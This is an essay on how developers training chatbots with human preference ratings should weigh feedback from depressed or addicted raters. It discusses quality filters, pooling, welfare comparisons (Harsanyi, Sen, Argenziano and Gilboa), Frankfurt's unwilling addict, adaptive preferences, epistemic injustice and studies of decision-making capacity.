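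If raters have authority as representatives, even a careless rater has some claim to be heard, just as a legislator who has not read a bill can still vote on it. When a rater fails an attention check, a developer who takes this view could invite them to look again before it deletes their pick.

Developers often leave the rater's role unclear. InstructGPT's raters were asked to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that a rater could not tell whether to judge this by company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Coyne also warns against claiming the public's authority for a model while removing raters who disagree with the company. This makes the raters seem to share responsibility for choices the company made.

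### A dosage, a tone and a reply about self-harm

Strict filters suit questions of fact, such as whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine. A developer can test raters on doses that a pharmacist has verified and weight their picks by how reliably they get those right. A depressed rater who makes more errors than others then rightly loses influence. But the weight should come from that person's own answers, because a diagnosis is weak evidence of how well someone can check a dose. Agreement scores are riskier here, because they would penalise a rater who knows better if most of the others share a misconception.

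The choice between the upbeat and the plain reply is mainly about tone. Coyne would generally leave tone to the designers, partly because a company has an interest in how its product sounds. On that view, a company may choose a cheerful house style and drop raters who don't apply it. The depressed rater is then judged on how well she applies that style, which is the job she was hired to do, rather than on her own taste.

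But Coyne goes too far in saying there is no moral need to consult anyone else about tone. When someone writes that nothing has seemed worth doing for weeks, whether they keep talking may depend on the tone of the reply. If the company also says the style reflects what users want, the raters are giving evidence about preferences, and discounting hesitant raters would misstate that evidence.

A reply to someone who mentions self-harm involves all three roles. Clinicians can help establish whether the reply contains dangerous information, and a developer may check their answers strictly. How gentle the reply should be depends largely on what people in that position want, so the developer can't use agreement scores to check those ratings. Reasonable people also disagree about whether a chatbot should keep talking or stop and direct the person to a crisis line. Under Coyne's scheme, either the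 designers or representatives of the public would decide contested questions like this, with the public preferred where democratic legitimacy matters.

PluriHarms shows how a quality filter could go wrong. It includes two prompts about objects that people use to injure themselves, one of which adds that the writer wants to avoid the risks. Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find that prompt less harmful. Of 98 raters, 11% scored it more than 15 points higher than the other, and the researchers took this as a sign that those raters had no real opinion. But a single researcher decided which answer to expect, and the average scores for the two prompts were only about five points apart. Someone who has self-harmed might have good reason to distrust the reassuring wording, and Coyne notes that people in the relevant situation can often anticipate harms that outsiders miss.

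A rater's single choice between two complete replies doesn't show how they judged the danger, the tone and the decision to keep talking individually. Coyne therefore recommends asking about each quality separately, with different raters, instructions and checks for each. This costs more, and the developer still has to decide how much each answer should count towards the final reward. Coyne treats that as another judgment that designers could make themselves, seek evidence about or hand to representatives.

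## Whether a weaker response means a smaller stake

A developer deciding how much a rater's answers should count would like to know the rater's stake, or how much the outcome matters to them. When pooling reduces the weight of raters' picks, someone who cares a great deal but expresses it weakly could lose much more than someone with little at stake.

### What picks reveal

How often a rater picks each reply depends only on β × gap, so we can't distinguish a rater with a low β from one with a small gap by their picks alone. Suppose the depressed rater prefers the plain reply by 0.6 with β = 0.5, and another rater prefers it by 0.3 with β = 1. Both pick it 57% of the time, and they would repeat their answers equally often if they saw the pair again, but the depressed rater's stake is twice as large.

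This can change which reply is better. Suppose half of all raters pick the plain reply 57% of the time, and the other half have β = 1 and prefer the upbeat reply by 0.4. The upbeat reply then wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher score. The first half's picks fit a gap of 0.3 with β = 1 and a gap of 0.6 with β = 0.5 equally well. If the gap is 0.3, the upbeat reply has the higher average value and the scores rank the two replies correctly. If the gap is 0.6, the plain reply is better on average.

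Travel economists have the same problem when they use people's route choices to infer how much those people care about cost and journey time. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, show that the standard model estimates only the product of a person's consistency and the weight they give each feature. Several newer models appeared to separate the two and fitted the data better. Hess and Rose attribute the better fit to those models' more flexible assumptions about how people vary.

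The ratio between a rater's preference weights is easier to estimate than their absolute sizes, because the rater's consistency scales every weight equally and so cancels out. A developer could learn that a rater cares three times as much about accuracy as about warmth. But if both weights are half the usual size, the rater might be less consistent or might care half as much about everything. Anhedonia makes this ambiguity especially hard to resolve, since a general loss of interest could weaken many preferences together.

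A more elaborate reward model would still need a target, meaning the quantity it is supposed to estimate. Liu and colleagues call choosing that target the central statistical challenge. It could be the average value to everyone, the value to a particular group or something else. They leave open when sparse and conflicting comparisons are enough to estimate it.

### The utilitarian case for leaving the weights alone

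Someone could accept that picks are ambiguous and still defend the weights that pooling produces. The defence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The best reply is the one that gives people the most welfare in total.
2. The strength of a person's response measures how much welfare is at stake for them.
3. Depressed raters respond less strongly to the difference between replies.
4. Their preferences should therefore move the total less.

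On this view, a unit of welfare counts the same whoever receives it, but the depressed rater has fewer units at stake.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill took the summing in the first premise for granted. The economist John Harsanyi argued for it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem, which Karni and Weymark (2024) restate in modern form in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, concerns an observer who ranks gambles on behalf of a whole society. It makes two main assumptions. The first is that everyone, including the observer, ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The second is that the observer is indifferent between two gambles if everyone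 else is, and prefers one if some people prefer it and nobody prefers the other. Such an observer must rank gambles by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

A small example shows why. Two people each value a helpful reply at 1 and an unhelpful one at 0. In one gamble, a coin decides which of them gets the helpful reply. In another, the coin decides whether both get it or neither does. Each person has an even chance of a helpful reply either way, so both are indifferent and the observer has to be indifferent too. If V is the value the observer gives to each outcome, then

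½V(1, 0) + ½V(0, 1) = ½V(1, 1) + ½V(0, 0)

This holds only if helping the second person adds the same amount to V whether or not the first person has been helped. An observer who wanted to avoid leaving one person out would have to give up one of the assumptions.

Harsanyi's theorem does not settle what the weights should be. Doubling all the numbers on one person's scale and halving that person's weight leaves the observer's ranking unchanged. So although the theorem supports adding people's welfare together, it cannot show whether a gap of 0.3 for a depressed rater is worth as much as the same gap for someone else. Karni and Weymark also describe an objection from Weymark and the economist Amartya Sen that the utilities in the theorem represent how people rank gambles and need not measure welfare at all.

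In another of Harsanyi's arguments, an observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, a key assumption is that different observers would make the same comparisons between lives, and critics have often disputed it. People who have been depressed and people who have not might well disagree about how bad it would be to be the depressed person.

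### Counting noticeable differences

The best support for the second premise comes from a proposal to set the weights using choices alone. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) develop the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 idea of measuring welfare in just-noticeable differences. A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change a person reliably detects, and psychologists usually set the threshold at 75% correct choices. They assume that when a change affects only one person, society should prefer it exactly when that person noticeably prefers it. From this they derive a sum in which each person's utility is divided by the size of their just-noticeable difference.

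In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks the better-liked reply 75% of the time when β × gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. One noticeable difference is therefore a gap of 1.10 for a rater with β = 1 and 2.20 for a rater with β = 0.5. The two raters who both picked the plain reply 57% of the time are each 0.27 of a noticeable difference from indifference, so counting in noticeable differences gives their preferences equal weight. This method weights each preference by β × gap / 1.10, and pooling weights mild preferences the same way, apart from the constant. If noticeable differences measure welfare, pooling gives mild preferences the right weight, and the developer doesn't need to separate β from the gap.

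The method works well in some of Argenziano and Gilboa's examples. A disabled driver is likely to notice every extra 100 metres between the parking space and the door, while other drivers may not, so the method favours reserving the nearest space for the disabled driver. But a rater can also miss a difference because she slept badly or cannot concentrate, both common in depression. Differences would then have to be larger for her to notice them, even if the reply mattered to her as much as ever. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that counting noticeable differences can seem counterintuitive.

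In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends a version that counts just-perceivable increments of happiness. This is closer to what utilitarians care about, but we can't tell from raters' picks alone how many such increments separate two replies.

### Sen's objection and the utility monster

Even if the response measured welfare perfectly, summing responses across raters could still be unfair. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagines dividing a fixed amount of income between a disabled person and a "pleasure-wizard", who gets twice as much utility from any given income. Suppose the total is 100 units, and the pleasure-wizard's utility is the square root of their income, while the disabled person's is half the square root of theirs.

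| Rule for dividing the income | Disabled person's income | Pleasure-wizard's income | Disabled person's utility | Pleasure-wizard's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | 20 | 80 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Equal incomes | 50 | 50 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| Equal utilities | 80 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

The disabled person already gets less from any income, and under the utilitarian rule they also receive a quarter as much of it. Depressed raters could lose twice in a similar way. Someone with anhedonia may enjoy any reply less than other people do, and a model trained on raters' pooled choices then gives replies that suit the others better. The comparison applies only where the two groups' preferences conflict, because a single reply may please both, whereas money given to one person is lost to another.

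Sen had earlier proposed the Weak Equity Axiom, which requires that if one person is worse off than another at every level of income, the worse-off person should receive more income. In the example, the disabled person would have to get more than 50 units, even if they gained only a hundredth as much from each unit as the pleasure-wizard. That would sacrifice a great deal of welfare for very little. By 1979, Sen thought the axiom was stronger than he needed to argue against utilitarianism. It's enough to hold that being worse off gives a person some claim to income, in addition to any claim based on how much they would gain.

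A moderate view of this kind could change the result for raters. In the earlier example, half of raters preferred the plain reply by either 0.3 or 0.6, and the rest preferred the upbeat reply by 0.4. Suppose 0.3 is correct, and the raters who preferred the plain reply are depressed and worse off. If the developer counts each unit of benefit to them as 1.5, the plain reply leads 0.45 to 0.4. So even if depressed raters have a smaller stake, it doesn't follow that they should have less influence.

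Sen is just as critical of always putting the worst-off person first. That rule ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above utilities of 10 and 1, however much the better-off person loses. Applied to raters, it would let a slight preference among the most depressed users decide the style of replies for everyone.

Robert Nozick's utility monster is the opposite of Sen's disabled person. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) imagines creatures that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. A utilitarian would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to them. Choosing the reply with the higher total value would likewise let one rater who prefers a reply by 200 overrule 99 raters who each prefer the other by 1.

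Pooled picks prevent this, because one person's picks can never count for more than a full vote. With β = 1 for everyone, the first reply wins 72% of comparisons. But anyone who welcomes this limit on the monster's influence has given up the principle that influence should be proportional to the size of the response, so they need another reason to give less weight to people who respond weakly. One possible reason is that the monster, unlike a person with a flat response, threatens everybody else. That would justify limiting the influence of very strong preferences without increasing the influence of weak ones.

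### Low enjoyment now and large gains later

Utilitarians have a good reply to Sen, and Sen concedes part of it. A person with low welfare can still gain more than others from an extra unit of help, and in that case maximising total welfare directs more help to that person. Sen's objection applies only when someone is worse off and also gains less, but he insists that nothing rules this out.

People with depression may often have a large stake in a reply even though they respond weakly to reward. A person who gets little pleasure from a witty reply could benefit enormously from one that persuades them to see a doctor, while a healthy user who reads the same advice gains nothing. A utilitarian would then give great weight to how replies affect depressed people when they ask for help. The second premise of the case for leaving the pooled weights alone would fail, because a rater's hesitant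 pick today doesn't measure what the advice might do for them over the next few months.

This argument is weaker for requests to fix a spreadsheet or plan a holiday. If anhedonia does make the answers to such requests matter less to a person, a utilitarian has no reason to give that person's preferences more weight.

### Giving everyone the same scale

Because picks do not show how one person's gaps compare with another's, a developer could treat everyone's scale as equal. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) uses range normalisation, rescaling each person's utilities so that their worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1, and then adds them up. If depression halved all of a person's gaps, rescaling would undo the halving.

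Karni and Weymark explain how to measure positions on this scale. Suppose a rater is indifferent between getting a particular reply for sure and having a 70% chance of their favourite reply, with their least favourite otherwise. The reply is then worth 0.7 to them. Ordinary preference data includes no such gambles. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their approach treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not. They defend this as an ethical principle rather than a demonstrated fact.

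Range normalisation depends only on the values a person gives their best and worst options. Suppose a rater values 50 replies at 1 and another 50 at 0. A second rater agrees about 99 of them but finds the remaining reply unbearable and values it at −9. The second rater's range is ten times as wide, so after rescaling, their preferences among the other 99 replies count for a tenth as much as the first rater's. Someone who is badly upset by a few replies could therefore lose most of their say over the rest. Dhillon and Mertens accept that the comparison of two replies can depend on what else is available, and they relax a standard condition of voting theory to allow it.

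Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for giving everyone's values the same variance, a measure of how far they spread around their average. In the example, the unbearable reply would then reduce the second rater's weight on ordinary replies to about 47% of the first rater's, not 10%. They mainly address how a person torn between moral theories should act, and aim to give each theory an equal say, but they say their arguments also apply to comparisons between people. They object that range normalisation favours theories that sort nearly everything into right or wrong over theories that recognise a few extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

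Variance normalisation also requires choosing which replies to include and how often each one occurs. If the set contains many prompts about loneliness, people with strong views on those prompts will have a wide spread of values, and rescaling will reduce their weight on everything else.

Neither method can rescale the values of a rater who is completely indifferent between all replies, because the range and variance of those values are zero and rescaling would mean dividing by zero. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues leave the values of a completely indifferent theory unchanged, which is harmless because equal values don't favour any option. Karni and Weymark's assumptions rule out complete indifference.

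A nearly indifferent rater is harder to deal with. Suppose the rewards someone assigns to their best and worst replies differ by only 0.01. Range normalisation multiplies their gaps by 100 and gives them as much say as anybody else. With β = 1, they would pick their best reply over their worst 50.25% of the time, and a developer would need about 160,000 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split by two standard errors. With any realistic amount of data, rescaling would mostly magnify random variation in their choices.

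A rater may instead be indifferent to one question and care about others. If the developer rescales each question separately, even the slightest preference becomes a full-strength one. With only two replies, the better-liked reply always gets 1 and the other gets 0, so range normalisation becomes majority voting. In the earlier example, where 70% mildly preferred the upbeat reply and 30% more strongly preferred the plain one, the upbeat reply would win easily. Rescaling each question separately can also produce circular results, as pooled picks sometimes do.

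Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues therefore prefer to rescale across all the choices a person might face. This keeps a small preference small on questions that matter little to the person, while still correcting for a tendency to respond weakly to everything. It is much harder, because the developer has to know how each reply compares with all the others the person might see.

Normalisation applies the same correction whether a flat response comes from inconsistency or from a small stake. Treating the corrected response as a measure of welfare is implausible for raters with anhedonia, which by definition involves less interest or pleasure. The correction makes more sense as a rule of fairness for raters who represent the public, since citizens' votes count equally however much they enjoy life.

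### Patients or the public?

Health economists often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in worse health usually counts as a fraction. Health economists have long disagreed about whose responses should determine that fraction.

*Sick but satisfied* (Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya, 2013) describes the EQ-5D, a widely used questionnaire that the UK body that assesses treatments for the health service recommended at the time. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each had three levels, roughly no, moderate and severe problems, so the questionnaire could describe 243 states of health. Economists have usually asked members of the public to value such states, most often by imagining them.

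Supporters of using the public's values argue that the public pays for the health service and that anyone might need it. Critics answer that healthy people are bad at imagining illness. They tend to picture the shock of becoming disabled, but people who live with a disability often adapt and report a better life than outsiders expect.

Using patients' own values instead of the public's can weaken patients' claims to treatment. Suppose the public values a year with some condition at 0.6 and patients who have adapted to it value the year at 0.8. A cure that lasts ten years is worth 4 QALYs by the public's values but only 2 by the patients'. Sen makes a similar point about a disabled person with a jolly disposition, who loses any claim to extra help if only happiness counts.

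Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, distinguish decision utility, which is how much people want an outcome, from experienced utility, which is how the outcome feels. They argue that decision utility is unlikely to provide meaningful data about experiences. The distinction matters particularly for depression. A person may get used to a wheelchair and stop thinking about it for much of the day, but low mood affects the experiences that would otherwise help someone adapt. If people adapt less to depression, a measure of experienced utility would tend to show a larger loss from depression than from many physical disabilities.

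A rater's pick is a form of decision utility. A depressed person's picks could show little preference between replies even though their daily experience is much worse than other people's, and an economist looking only at the picks would conclude that little was at stake. Asking other raters to judge what helps depressed users has the same weakness as asking the public to value an illness. Those raters might think the upbeat reply is obviously kinder. Depressed people's own judgments may not always reflect their interests either, since people can lower their hopes to fit their circumstances.

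### What could fix the scale

Further comparisons of replies would not separate consistency from value, but Hess and Rose say that adding a separate measurement that depends on consistency should make this possible. Raters could answer questions with right answers, such as which of two summaries leaves out a fact. If a depressed rater makes no more mistakes than other people, her hesitant picks about tone are more likely to reflect a small gap in how much she values the replies. If she makes many more mistakes, her preferences may be stronger than her picks suggest. This assumes that raters are as consistent about tone as they are about facts.

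A developer could also measure gaps in money. Suppose one rater prefers the plain reply by 0.6, another by 0.3, and a dollar is worth 0.3 to each. To accept the upbeat reply, the first would want about $2 and the second about $1. Consistency doesn't affect these amounts, because it applies equally to the reply and the money. But people with less money usually value a dollar more, and anhedonia may reduce the value of money too. If it halved the value of both the reply and the dollar, the rater would ask for the same payment as before.

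Argenziano and Gilboa mention response times and brain imaging as data that psychologists would use but textbook consumer models leave out. A rater who answers erratically within a second or two may be rushing. Slow, erratic answers are harder to interpret because they could come from a close choice or from the slowed thinking that often accompanies depression.

To learn about experienced utility, a developer could randomly give users different replies and ask how they felt an hour or a week later. This would measure how replies affect people instead of how firmly people choose them. The results still wouldn't be fully comparable between people, because a one-point improvement in mood may mean more to one person than to another. In *On Ethics and Economics*, a review for the London Review of Books, the philosopher John Broome argues that comparing different people's good always involves a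 value judgment, even though it is also a matter of fact.

For some outcomes, that value judgment is fairly easy. Sen cites the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's distinction between how urgent a need is and how strongly a person wants it met. Sen thinks objective facts, such as whether someone is hungry or cold, can count alongside a person's tastes. A developer could likewise decide that connecting a suicidal user with help matters equally for everyone, however weakly a rater's picks reflect it. The choice between a cheerful and a plain tone involves no comparable objective need, so the developer has to rely more on how people respond to the replies.

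## Whether feedback given in depression or addiction speaks for the person

A developer who relies on how people respond to replies assumes that their responses are a good guide to what they want or to what would help them. Someone could accept that a depressed or addicted rater has a large stake in a reply and still doubt this. The doubt rests on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Depression and addiction produce some of the preferences that people express when they rate replies.
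2. A preference that comes from a symptom is not really the person's own, or is not good evidence of what is good for them.
3. Developers should therefore give such preferences less weight.

Unlike the case for quality filters, this argument applies even to a rater who reads carefully and gives the same answer every time.

Some preferences seem to come from symptoms. A craving makes a person want a drink, and Arens and Stangier's depressed participants chose sad music more often than the others did (51% against 32%). But it is hard to tell which individual choices a symptom caused. Suppose depression caused the whole difference in that study and made nobody less likely to choose a sad clip. Then depressed participants would have made about 63% of their sad choices (32 of every 51) anyway. A developer who discarded all 51 would mostly be discarding choices that depression didn't cause.

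A preference is not disqualified just because a symptom shaped it. Good moods shape preferences too, and nobody proposes to discount raters whose good night's sleep led them to prefer an upbeat reply. Anyone who would discount feedback shaped by symptoms needs a reason to treat symptoms differently from other causes.

### The unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt's paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives one such reason, which is that people can act on a desire they do not accept as their own. Lecture notes from Pomona College set out his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a particular first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. Frankfurt's example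 of someone with a second-order desire but no second-order volition is a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving, in order to understand patients, but does not want to take the drug.

Frankfurt then compares three people with the same addiction. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to act on his desire not to take it. When he takes it anyway, he can say that "a force other than his own" moved him. The wanton addict never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. Frankfurt does not count his will as free, because he would crave the drug whatever he thought about it. But in Frankfurt's view he still takes the drug freely, because he wants to act on that craving.

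Of the three, only the unwilling addict rejects his own preference, which gives a developer a reason to discount it. Suppose a man who is trying to stop drinking asks a chatbot whether one drink tonight would matter. The permissive reply is that one won't hurt, and the steadying reply helps him get through the next hour. When he is calm, he prefers the steadying reply by 2, so with β = 1 he picks it 88% of the time. During a craving, he prefers the permissive reply by 1 and picks the steadying one only 27% of the time. If 60% of his conversations about drinking happen during cravings, he picks the steadying reply in 51% of his comparisons.

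His record then makes him look nearly indifferent, although he has a firm preference whenever he is calm. Dropping him from the data would also discard the picks he made while calm. If the developer dropped only the picks he made during cravings, the steadying reply would account for 88% of the rest.

Frankfurt's test is harder to apply to real raters because a pick shows what someone preferred, but not whether they wanted to prefer it. Second-order desires can also be distorted. Whether they are always what people really want is a question raised in the Pomona notes, and depression gives a reason to doubt it. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) quotes a warning that guilt may make depressed people believe they deserve to suffer. Such a person might want comfort and wish that they didn't. A developer who applied Frankfurt's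 test would then discount the desire for comfort and follow the wish that came from guilt.

### Seeing the good without being moved

In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), the philosopher Michael Stocker describes a different gap between what people value and what moves them. Tiredness, apathy, despair or a feeling of futility can leave people with little motivation to seek what is good, even though they don't believe there is less good to seek. Stocker writes, in a passage quoted in Swartzer's *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression* (2015), that a person in such a depression often "sees all the good to be won or saved" but lacks the will, interest, desire or strength.

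Swartzer also recounts an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Eve becomes severely depressed after unexpectedly losing her spouse and children. She still believes she has a duty to care for her sick uncle but has no motivation to do it. An old word for this condition is accidie. Tenenbaum (2009), in *Evaluation without Motivation?*, describes it as a state in which someone apparently accepts that various things are valuable but is not motivated to pursue any of them.

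The unwilling addict craves something he rejects, whereas Eve has no motivation to pursue something she values. The table compares what their choices might show if they rated replies. It also includes a depressed person who has lost hope and no longer sees the good that Stocker's person sees.

| Rater | What they value | What moves them | What their picks may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict during a craving | Staying sober | The craving | A preference they reject when calm |
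| Willing addict | The drug | The craving | A preference they endorse |
| Depressed person as Stocker describes | Much the same as when well | Very little | The preference they have when well, perhaps more weakly |
| Depressed person without hope | Little, because nothing seems likely to help | Very little | Too little support for replies that would help |

A developer who gives less weight to the picks the unwilling addict makes during cravings therefore moves the model closer to what the addict wants for himself. But giving less weight to the hesitant picks of Stocker's depressed person moves the model further from what she values, because pooling has already weakened those picks.

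Low motivation might not affect her picks at all. Choosing between two replies takes much less motivation than acting on either one, and someone who can't face ringing a doctor may still see that the advice to ring is sound. She may choose as consistently as anyone else when the developer asks which reply gives better advice, but a general loss of desire could bring her closer to an even split when it asks which reply she would rather receive. Researchers could test this by asking depressed and healthy raters both questions about the same pairs of replies.

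Swartzer warns against concluding too much from cases like Eve's. Some philosophers use them to argue that a moral judgment cannot itself be a source of motivation, since a depressed person can make the judgment without feeling moved. They assume that a mental state is never a source of motivation if someone can ever be in it without being motivated. Swartzer replies that, on this assumption, desires probably wouldn't be sources of motivation either. If depression can stop even a desire from moving someone, a rater's weak response doesn't show that she has stopped wanting the better reply.

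### Sour grapes and disabled people's judgments

A preference can be a person's own and still be a poor guide to what is good for them. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has adjusted it to poor options in a way that makes it unreliable. According to *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), the standard accounts, developed by Jon Elster and his critics, start from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fault lies in how he formed the preference. He doesn't notice why he changed his mind, and his new belief doesn't fit his other beliefs about fruit. If he had accepted that he couldn't reach the grapes and deliberately learned to like lower-hanging fruit, his preference would not count as adaptive in this sense.

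The depressed rater would pick the plain reply whether or not her dislike of the upbeat one is sour grapes. Perhaps she can't face the five activities the upbeat reply lists and has concluded that activity never helps anyone. Or perhaps she knows that five is too many for this week and wants a less demanding reply, which is sensible planning around a real limit.

Martha Nussbaum objects that we should judge a preference by its content rather than by how it formed. Most adults have given up childhood dreams, such as becoming the world's best opera singer, often without noticing, and nobody distrusts their later career preferences. When educational videos made women more aware of their options, she argues, people saw the result as progress because they already valued self-respect and economic independence. Videos that taught women to hide in the house all day would also have changed preferences,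 but nobody would call that an improvement.

On this view, a society deciding what everyone should have the opportunity to enjoy should not count people's habitual preferences to go without central human goods, such as bodily health. A developer might reason similarly about users who prefer that a chatbot never mention treatment for depression. Because health is a central good, their preference would not be a reason to hide that treatment exists.

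Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, replies that this approach would dismiss disabled people's sound judgments about their own lives. If the list of central goods includes bodily health, a physically disabled life lacks one of those goods, and anyone who prefers that life has the wrong preference by definition. Yet many disabled people flourish. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* raises the further worry that the approach is circular, because the list is supposed to come from people with reliable preferences, but a preference counts as reliable only if it favours what is on the list.

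The same circular reasoning could be used to dismiss feedback from depressed raters. A developer who was sure that cheerfulness is good for people could treat every preference for a plain tone as a symptom, and then no feedback from depressed people could show that the developer was wrong.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* distinguishes two reasons to set a preference aside. The preference may be a poor guide to the person's well-being or a poor guide to what they are entitled to. Sen's figures from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine, illustrate the difference. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows were more often malnourished. Some of the widows may have been deceiving themselves. Others, as the philosopher Serene Khader points out, may have reasonably chosen to feed their children first. Either way,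 their answers don't justify giving the widowers priority for healthcare, and a government can decide this without calling any of the women irrational.

Developers can similarly make sure that every user gets accurate safety information, even if some depressed users say they don't need it, without judging whether those users' preferences are sound. The argument doesn't apply to tone, because nobody is entitled to a cheerful reply.

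The comparison with disability may also give too much weight to preferences formed in depression, since a person may reject these on recovery, whereas a disabled person may stand by a preference for decades. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* cites a UK study suggesting that most psychiatric patients who regained the capacity to decide about treatment approved of the treatment they had received, even where doctors had overridden their wishes. This gives some support to discounting what people say when they are very ill. However, the finding covers psychiatric patients in general and decisions about treatment, which are far more serious than a choice of tone. Patients may also have come to approve of something they could no longer change, which would make their approval adaptive too.

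### When to believe what patients say

Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, argue that doctors often give too little weight to what psychiatric patients tell them. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice, in which prejudice against a group leads a listener to believe its members less than they deserve. In Fricker's example, a white police officer stops a Black driver and, because of racial prejudice, doesn't believe the driver owns the car.

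Crichton and colleagues identify three general reasons why psychiatric patients may not be believed. Mental illness often brings disadvantages, such as unemployment and isolation, for which other people blame the patient. Medical training teaches doctors to trust test results more than patients' reports, although psychiatry has almost no objective tests. Negative stereotypes persist even when evidence contradicts them. In one of their cases, a young man on a ward in Munich said he was a relative of the Soviet leader. The consultant took this for a psychotic delusion, but it was true.

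They advise accepting what patients say about their own desires and beliefs unless there is good reason not to, because patients have access to many of these that nobody else does. This advice suits questions such as whether a reply's tone is tiring. An outsider can correct a rater about whether a treatment works much more easily than about how a sentence strikes her.

The article is an editorial that relies on a few cases, so it cannot show how often doctors wrongly disbelieve patients. Giving someone's word less weight is also not always an injustice in Fricker's sense. People have good reason to disbelieve a known liar, and Crichton and colleagues accept that people need generalisations to judge credibility and that many of these are reliable. A developer would have a good reason to give a rater less weight if that person often misread replies, but doing so because of a diagnosis would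 require evidence that the diagnosis predicts poor judgments. The evidence on choice consistency is too weak to show this.

Plain pooling doesn't fit Fricker's definition well either. It reduces the influence of hesitant picks without anyone knowing who is depressed, so no listener's prejudice is involved. *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* also describes Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, in which people's experiences are hard to understand because society lacks the concepts to interpret them. A form that offers two replies and no way to say "neither" has a slightly similar effect, but hermeneutical injustice requires that prejudice maintain the gap in concepts. Depressed raters might still have a complaint about fairness, but it would need a different basis.

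If depressed people saw the world more accurately than others, that would strengthen the case for counting their feedback. The theory of depressive realism, which is about 40 years old, holds that they are less prone to optimism about their own control or performance. In a typical test, like the one in *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample*, participants judge how much control they had over an outcome that their actions did not affect.

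In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested whether people with more depressive symptoms judge their control more accurately and are less overconfident. Their preregistered study of 246 online workers and 134 students found no evidence of either. The participants were not a clinical sample, so the study doesn't settle the question for severe depression. But it removes a popular reason for trusting depressed raters more than others, and gives no reason to trust them less.

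### How often depression impairs decisions

Doctors already have a test for when illness should stop someone from making a decision. Hindmarch and colleagues describe an influential model in which patients have decision-making capacity if they can express a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for their own situation, and reason with it. Each ability is a matter of degree, but the final judgment is a yes or no on whether the patient has capacity.

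Hindmarch and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on depression and capacity. Their main figures for patients' decisions about their own treatment are below. Doctors mostly use electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) for severe depression.

| Patients | Basis for the judgment | Lacked capacity or showed impairment |
|---|---|---|
| 67 inpatients with depression | Clinician's judgment after a structured interview | 31% lacked capacity |
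| 96 inpatients referred for ECT, most with major depression | Physician's own judgment | 21.9% lacked capacity |
| 92 inpatients with major depression | Test scores for understanding, appreciation and reasoning | 23.9% showed impairment in at least one |
| 35 inpatients with moderate or severe depression | Physician's own judgment | 2.9% lacked capacity |

Even in hospital, then, most people with depression could decide about their own treatment. If a developer excluded everyone like the 67 inpatients, it would exclude more than two people with capacity for each person without it. The estimate that 31% lacked capacity has an uncertainty range of 20% to 44%, so most had capacity even at the upper end. Raters at home are probably less ill on average than these inpatients, and choosing between two paragraphs is less demanding than deciding about ECT.

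Among 64 inpatients with non-psychotic disorders, 46 of whom had depression, low mood was much more severe in those without capacity than in those with it (a difference of 1.25 standard deviations). With a gap that large, a randomly chosen patient without capacity would have more severe low mood than a randomly chosen patient with capacity about 81% of the time. *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients* gives another reason for caution with people who are acutely ill.

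The figures may also understate impairment. In the group of 92 inpatients, appreciation was the ability most often impaired (12.0%, against 7.6% for reasoning and 5.4% for understanding). The standard test of appreciation draws on US court rulings about refusing antipsychotic drugs, and Hindmarch and colleagues think it probably works better for schizophrenia than for depression. A depressed patient can repeat every fact about a treatment and still be unable to imagine getting better. Doctors may not notice, because the patient's reasons can sound, in the words of two psychiatrists, like "Just the way I would think if it happened to me".

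The review also describes an argument by Carl Elliott that goes beyond the four abilities. Elliott suggests that severely depressed people may fully appreciate a risk but not care what happens to them. On his view, someone with too little concern for their own welfare cannot be accountable for a choice that endangers it. Hindmarch and colleagues reply that it is unclear how this differs from low self-esteem, which is common and does not by itself remove capacity.

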